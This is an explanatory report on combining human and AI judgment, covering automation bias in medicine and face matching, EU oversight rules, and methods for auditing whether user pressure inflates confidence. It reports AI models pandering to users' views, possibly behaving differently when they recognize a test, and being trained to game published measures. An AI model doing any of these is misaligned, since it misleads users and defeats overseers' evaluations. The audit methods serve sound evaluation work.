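None of the face-matching experiments compared the two orders, so the best evidence comes from medicine. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of ways for clinicians and AI to diagnose patients together. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), clinicians diagnosed better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first or the second opinion. But working together was not automatically better than using the AI alone. Both orders therefore have some support, and there is no clear reason to expect one to be much more accurate than the other.

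*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) also compares doctors who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestions with doctors who used the AI throughout. However, the first group were junior specialists and the second were residents, so differences in training could explain any difference in results.

One argument for letting the person go first is that wrong suggestions can be very persuasive. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions supposedly from an AI system.

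| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps combine the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones, so they overstate the harm. The first ten suggestions were also all correct, to make the system seem credible. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* provides a cleaner comparison because the same doctors read the scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings with AI, compared with 19 of 30 without it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

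A suggestion can also influence a score without changing the decision. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, residents gave higher likelihood scores with AI assistance, but the assistance did not significantly affect the overall category they assigned.

These studies show that seeing a suggestion can sway doctors, but they did not test whether recording a judgment first would have protected them. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, nevertheless recommends an independent first reading. It also recommends recording when the pathologist overrules the AI.

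A person who records their own view before seeing the AI's answer can still benefit from that answer. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* reports that emergency specialists improved by 42.6 percentage points on subtle cases of collapsed lung when AI was used as a second reader. It also cites evidence that junior doctors gain the most from correct AI suggestions and are harmed the most by wrong ones. Less experienced people may therefore have the most reason to record their own view first.

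If the person goes first, the AI should not see the person's answer. Lopez and colleagues reanalysed data from the trial by Everett and colleagues using GPT-4o. The model listed at least three of the clinician's diagnoses in 8% of simulations when it worked alone, but in 79% after it saw the clinician's reasoning. A doctor who took that agreement as a second opinion would largely be seeing their own opinion repeated.

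The safest arrangement is for the person and the AI to each judge the case before seeing the other's answer. Someone can then compare the two answers. But as *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* points out, resolving disagreements can correct the AI's errors only if the human readers don't share them.

Having the person judge first seems best when their judgment has to count as separate evidence, as it would in court. It makes less sense at a passport gate, where the software may be much more accurate than the person and travellers can't wait for a full comparison.

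### The costs of hiding and recording

Withholding a good hypothesis can make a model's answer worse. In the experiment by Lopez and colleagues, an expert's reasoning made all 21 versions more likely to list the correct diagnosis, by 20.4 percentage points on average. That is almost four times the average loss from misleading input. If these averages held in practice, sharing a list of diagnoses would help overall as long as the correct one was on it more than about 21% of the time:

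5.4 / (5.4 + 20.4) ≈ 21%

But the expert's list always contained the correct diagnosis, so some of the improvement came from models repeating it. A doctor who has already thought of the right diagnosis learns little when the model repeats it. Asking the model first and showing it the list afterwards keeps most of the benefit and also reveals what the model could find unaided. The same applies to face recognition scores, which the protocol delays but does not discard.

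People may still give the delayed information too little weight. Suppose face-matching software is right 95% of the time and a reviewer is right 75% of the time. If the team always keeps the reviewer's first verdict, it will be right only 75% of the time, no better than the reviewer alone. Teams in the face-matching experiments were already less accurate than their most accurate systems. Recording a weak judgment does no harm by itself, but the agency needs a rule for disagreements that reflects how accurate each side has been on cases with known answers. For a possible arrest, the rule might be to send every disagreement to another blind reviewer, because a false match does more harm than a delay.

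Recording an early judgment could also bias the final one, though the direction of the effect is hard to predict. People might defend a first verdict to avoid looking careless, but in the experiment with Polish criminal cases, an early rating seemed to make participants more responsive to later evidence.

Reviewers could reduce the risk by recording what they observe, such as "ears differ, nose similar, jaw hidden", along with a provisional verdict. Someone else could then make the final decision from both records. With a language model, the operator can remove the problem by asking for the final answer in a session that does not contain the first answer.

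These steps take time, which may be hard to justify for a routine question. A company could ask a single neutral question when little is at stake and save the staged version for decisions that could seriously harm someone. Police have less excuse to skip the stages before an arrest, especially when months have passed since the search.

### The EU's oversight duty

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities from this rule if they consider it disproportionate.

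The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses such as remote face recognition, and from August 2, 2028 to high-risk AI in products that EU safety laws already cover.

Awareness of automation bias may not help much on its own, since volunteers told to ignore a computer's verdict still followed it to some extent. The article does not require agencies to hide scores from reviewers or to keep the second person from learning the first person's answer, so two people could satisfy the rule after both have seen the software's result.

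Osborne, in *Why Forensic Science Needs to Protect Human Intelligence*, warns that human oversight can become symbolic. A scientist may approve a result without understanding it, or a polished summary may influence the person checking the result. Osborne argues that meaningful oversight requires people to have the ability, authority, time, training and information to challenge the system. A log of first and final verdicts would help an agency see whether reviewers do challenge it. If they always drop their own verdict when the software disagrees, even on test cases where the software is wrong, their approval adds no protection.

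## Testing whether pressure inflates confidence

To measure how much operator pressure inflates confidence, an organization needs to ask questions with known answers, both with and without pressure, and record and compare the confidence that the system or reviewer states. It can then change how people work and repeat the test.

### Designing the audit

The questions should resemble the organization's own work. A law firm could use settled points of law, and a police unit could use photographs of volunteers. The auditor puts each question to the system in three separate sessions. After the first answer, a scripted user does one of the following:

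- asks the system to double-check, without suggesting an answer (neutral)
- insists on the right answer, without giving a reason (user right)
- insists on a wrong answer, in otherwise identical words (user wrong)

The auditor then asks for a final answer and a confidence rating, using the same wording every time. The design also works for human reviewers, but each condition needs different people or different cases, because a person would remember the question.

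Without the neutral request, an auditor would blame pressure for changes that any request to reconsider might cause. When Basta and colleagues tested seven models, a neutral request changed 0% to 21% of right answers and 3% to 40% of wrong ones, depending on the model.

The number of options also affects how much information the user's opinion carries. If the user is right half the time, the opinion carries none on a two-option question but some on a four-option question. With four options, the user names a particular option in 50% of trials if it is correct but in only about 17% if it is not, a likelihood ratio of 3. Some rise in confidence is then justified, so the auditor has to compare the rise in confidence with the rise in accuracy.

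Some pressure, such as a system prompt that forbids hedging, doesn't favor any particular answer. To test its effect, the auditor only needs to run the same questions with and without the instruction.

### Calculating inflation

Let C be the average stated confidence and A the accuracy, with p for pressured trials and n for neutral ones. Then:

inflation = (C_p − C_n) − (A_p − A_n)

Suppose that under pressure, confidence rises from 0.72 to 0.84 while accuracy falls from 0.70 to 0.69. The inflation is 0.12 − (−0.01) = 0.13, or 13 percentage points. The system was overconfident by 2 points without pressure and by 15 points with it.

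This average could come from two very different results:

| Condition | Confidence | Accuracy | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.72 | 0.70 | – |
| User right | 0.86 | 0.86 | −0.02 |
| User wrong | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Both kinds of pressure | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.13 |

Here the system becomes more confident whichever answer the user pushes, but only the right answer justifies the rise.

A system that ignored users completely would have zero inflation in every row, so it would look ideal if the auditor tested only users who were wrong. Testing users who were right reveals its weakness, because its accuracy would stay at 0.70 while the system in the table reached 0.86.

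Inflation measures a change, so the auditor should also report the starting point. If a system is right 75% of the time but states only 60% confidence, pressure that raises its confidence to 74% counts as 14 points of inflation but leaves the system better calibrated. Pressure is still a poor way to correct underconfidence, since the next user may push harder.

### What the Brier score adds

An average can hide opposite shifts. Suppose pressure makes a system less confident in its right answers and more confident in its wrong ones:

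| | Neutral | Pressured |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in 70 right answers | 80% | 71% |
| Confidence in 30 wrong answers | 50% | 71% |
| Average confidence | 71% | 71% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Brier score | 0.10 | 0.21 |

The inflation is zero, but the confidence ratings no longer help anyone find the errors. The Brier score detects this. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and a system that always says 50% scores 0.25. A wrong answer stated with 95% confidence has a squared difference of about 0.90, compared with about 0.30 for one stated with 55%.

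The Brier score can't replace the inflation figure, because it rises when confidence is too low as well as when it is too high, and can also rise when accuracy falls while confidence stays the same. An auditor who reports both measures, separately for each subject and each direction of pressure, is less likely to miss a problem.

### SWAY and the Pander Score

Two published measures avoid the need for known answers by testing whether a model's response follows the user's view.

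Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, add a sentence such as "It is certainly the case" to a question, then replace it with "It is certainly not the case". The question, the facts and the user's degree of certainty stay the same. The score compares how often the model answers yes:

S = log₁₀[(share of yes answers when nudged towards yes + τ) / (share of yes answers when nudged away + τ)]

The constant τ is one millionth and prevents division by zero. A score of zero means the nudges had no overall effect, and a score of 0.3 means the model said yes twice as often when nudged towards yes. On moral dilemmas from Reddit, Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52 (about 3.3 times as often) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13 (about 1.3 times).

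The formula's score depends on which answer is counted, and it can also depend heavily on τ. If a model answers yes to 90% of questions when nudged towards yes and 80% when nudged away, its score is about 0.05, but counting its no answers gives 0.30 for the same behavior. In one test, Mistral scored 5.97, close to the maximum of 6, because it never chose the first of two responses when nudged away from it. If τ had been one thousandth, the score would have been about 3. The raw percentages are easier to interpret in such cases.

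SWAY also records only which answer the model chose, not how sure it sounded. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures the certainty that ordinary text conveys. For each of 349 factual claims, two language models wrote roughly 32 messages, ranging from skeptical to convinced. The same two models estimated how probable each message, and each reply to it, made the claim sound. The score is 100 times the slope of the reply's log-odds against the message's log-odds, calculated within each claim and then averaged.

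A score of 20 means the reply moves about a fifth as far as the user does in log-odds. If the user's apparent belief rises from 50% to 90%, the user's odds rise from 1 to 9, and the reply's odds rise from 1 to 9^0.2 ≈ 1.55, a probability of 61%.

In conversation, the leading models ranged from 1 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. All 18 models scored higher when the user assigned a task that assumed the claim was true, such as writing a sign that contains a doubtful health statistic. Claude Fable 5 rose to 19 and GLM-5.2 to 70. An audit consisting only of questions could therefore miss much of the problem in an organization that mostly uses AI to write documents.

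| | SWAY | Pander Score | Inflation formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Direction of the user's view | Direction and strength of the user's view | Whether there is pressure |
| What stays the same | The question, the facts and the user's certainty | The claim | The question and the evidence |
| What it measures | Choice of answer | Certainty conveyed by the text | Stated confidence and accuracy |
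| Needs known answers | No | No | Yes |
| Main gap | No confidence, accuracy or neutral condition | No accuracy | Opposite shifts can cancel out |

A model that ignores everything users tell it would score well on both published measures. Bhalla and Gligorić checked for this by giving Claude Sonnet real evidence, and it did respond to the evidence. Neither measure is designed to detect whether an instruction makes a model sound more certain about everything, regardless of what the user believes.

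The Pander Score also depends on which models judge the responses. One judge, used alone, scored every model 6 to 34 points higher on assigned tasks than the other did. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so it is more trustworthy than the exact scores. Bhalla and Gligorić warn that developers could train models to do well on a published test by always disagreeing or hedging, so an organization has good reason to keep its own questions private.

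### Mock cases in ordinary work

An organization can test what reviewers do with a model's answers by inserting mock cases with known answers into its ordinary work. Testing the model alone can't show how reviewers use those answers. Forensic scientists call the method blind proficiency testing because examiners don't know which cases are tests.

Most laboratories tell examiners when they are being tested. Gardner, Kelley and Pan, in *Latent Print Proficiency Testing*, found that announced fingerprint tests used high-quality prints and that examiners may behave differently in them than in casework.

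The Houston Forensic Science Center, which serves the city's police, began blind testing in 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the center's quality staff invent a suspect and an offense, prepare evidence such as a crowbar that someone has handled, and send it through the police property room. A real officer agrees to have their name on the request. The center aims for one mock case for every 20 ordinary ones. Its *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026) shows that it submitted roughly 350 mock cases in 2025.

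By the end of 2018, examiners had completed 901 mock cases, and the laboratory judged them all satisfactory. The program still revealed faults that a test of the analysis alone would have missed. In one drug case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box for fingerprint processing, so the laboratory added another check.

An examiner's result can be rated "satisfactory" without being the right answer. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports 51 mock cases in which examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases. The examiners never matched items from different guns or excluded items from the same gun. But they called 74% of the different-gun comparisons and 31% of the same-gun comparisons inconclusive, an answer the laboratory accepts. An inconclusive result was 2.4 times as likely when the guns were different, so it was weak evidence against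 a match. The laboratory deliberately chose difficult items, so these rates may not apply to ordinary casework.

The Houston results also suggest that hiding the first examiner's conclusion reveals more disagreement. In 40 blind verifications of firearms cases, the two examiners initially disagreed eight times. In the 51 mock cases, where the second examiner could normally see the first conclusion, the laboratory documented only one such disagreement after introducing a formal policy in 2018. The two sets contained different cases, which weakens the comparison.

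Hundl and colleagues estimate that a blind testing program needs at least two full-time employees, though supplies cost little except in toxicology. A company that uses AI to answer routine questions could probably run one more cheaply, since its mock cases would be text.

### Testing reviewers when the culprit is absent

Some mock cases should have no match to find. *Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing*, by Gardner, Neuman and Kelley, examined Houston's fingerprint tests. According to CSAFE, the study covered 376 prints from 144 mock cases. The candidate list included the right person in only 41.7% of searches, even though that person was in the database. Examiners made no false identifications, but they did make other errors.

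A face recognition unit could adapt Houston's method, which stores volunteers' fingerprints in the local database under false names. The unit would add some volunteers' pictures to the gallery, leave others out, and search for both groups. Any identification of a volunteer who is not in the gallery would be an error. The unit would have to stop such a case before anyone acted on it, because the person wrongly identified could be a real member of the public.

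Logs of first and final verdicts show how reviewers' verdicts change after they see the software's scores. Suppose that in 300 mock cases, reviewers change 30 verdicts after seeing the scores, correcting 12 errors and introducing 18. Accuracy falls by two percentage points, although a split of 12 to 18 could easily be due to chance. Some reviewers should review the cases again without seeing the scores, to show how many verdicts would have changed anyway.

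The auditor can test the written report by asking people who don't know the case how probable the report makes the conclusion sound. If the software's confidence averages 72%, the reviewer's 75% and the readers' 90%, most of the inflation happened in the writing.

### How many questions to ask

Using the same questions in every condition greatly reduces the number of questions needed. Suppose accuracy is about 70%, and pressure changes one answer in six from right to wrong or from wrong to right. With 400 questions, the auditor can measure the change in accuracy to within about four percentage points. With different questions in each condition, the same precision would require about 1,000 questions per condition.

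A test also needs enough errors to show reliably how confident a model is when it is wrong. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested two models on 99 trivia questions, and each model made only eight or nine errors, which is too few. Harder questions would have produced more.

Asking 40 questions ten times each provides less information than asking 400 different questions, because the model may make the same mistake every time. In the trivia test, one model gave the same wrong answer in all three repeats for four of its nine errors, and the other did so for two of its eight. Basta and colleagues therefore grouped conversations about the same question when they calculated margins of error, to avoid overstating the precision of their results.

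Measuring rare errors takes larger samples. The Houston firearms examiners made no false identifications in 143 comparisons of items from different guns, but the true rate could still be about 2%, or higher because many comparisons came from the same case.

### Wording and wrong answer keys

Meyer and colleagues also asked for confidence in the same answers using different but equivalent wordings, such as asking for the probability that the answer was wrong. The ratings moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and 4% to 9% of them crossed a threshold of 80%. An auditor who worded the request differently in the neutral and pressured trials could mistake a change of this size for inflation caused by pressure. The auditor also needs to test several versions of the pressure, since one phrase may raise a model's confidence when another doesn't.

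Answer keys contain mistakes too. When Meyer and colleagues checked every answer marked wrong, measured accuracy rose from 86% to 91% for one model and from 88% to 92% for the other. They didn't check the answers marked right, so some errors may remain. A faulty key can make a confident correct answer look overconfident. If the answer stays the same under pressure, this mistake cancels out of the inflation figure, but it still distorts the Brier score.

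### When someone recognizes the test

Houston's examiners recognized 51 of the 901 completed mock cases. Some gave as their reason that the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer's, and one thought that a gun "smelled familiar". The laboratory gives examiners a gift card for spotting a mock case and charges them $1 for a wrong guess. It uses their reasons to make later mock cases more realistic.

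A language model might also respond differently to a prompt that looks like a test. Multiple-choice questions and identical scripted objections are obvious clues. An auditor could base mock cases on past requests, mix them with real requests, and ask human reviewers or another model to pick out the fakes. If the reviewers do no better than chance, the mock cases are probably realistic enough, though the tested model might still notice something the reviewers missed.

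### Real cases without known answers

In real cases, researchers rarely know the correct answer. A conviction is a poor substitute, because the match may have helped produce it. Cases that later evidence resolves are more useful, but like the known wrongful arrests, they may not be typical.

Even when nobody knows the right answer, an organization can run copies of a real case with and without pressure. If the final answer is the same in both, its accuracy is also the same, so the inflation is the change in stated confidence. For example, if confidence rises from 70% to 85% without new evidence, pressure raised it by 15 points. This method leaves out cases in which pressure changed the answer, so the organization should count those separately.
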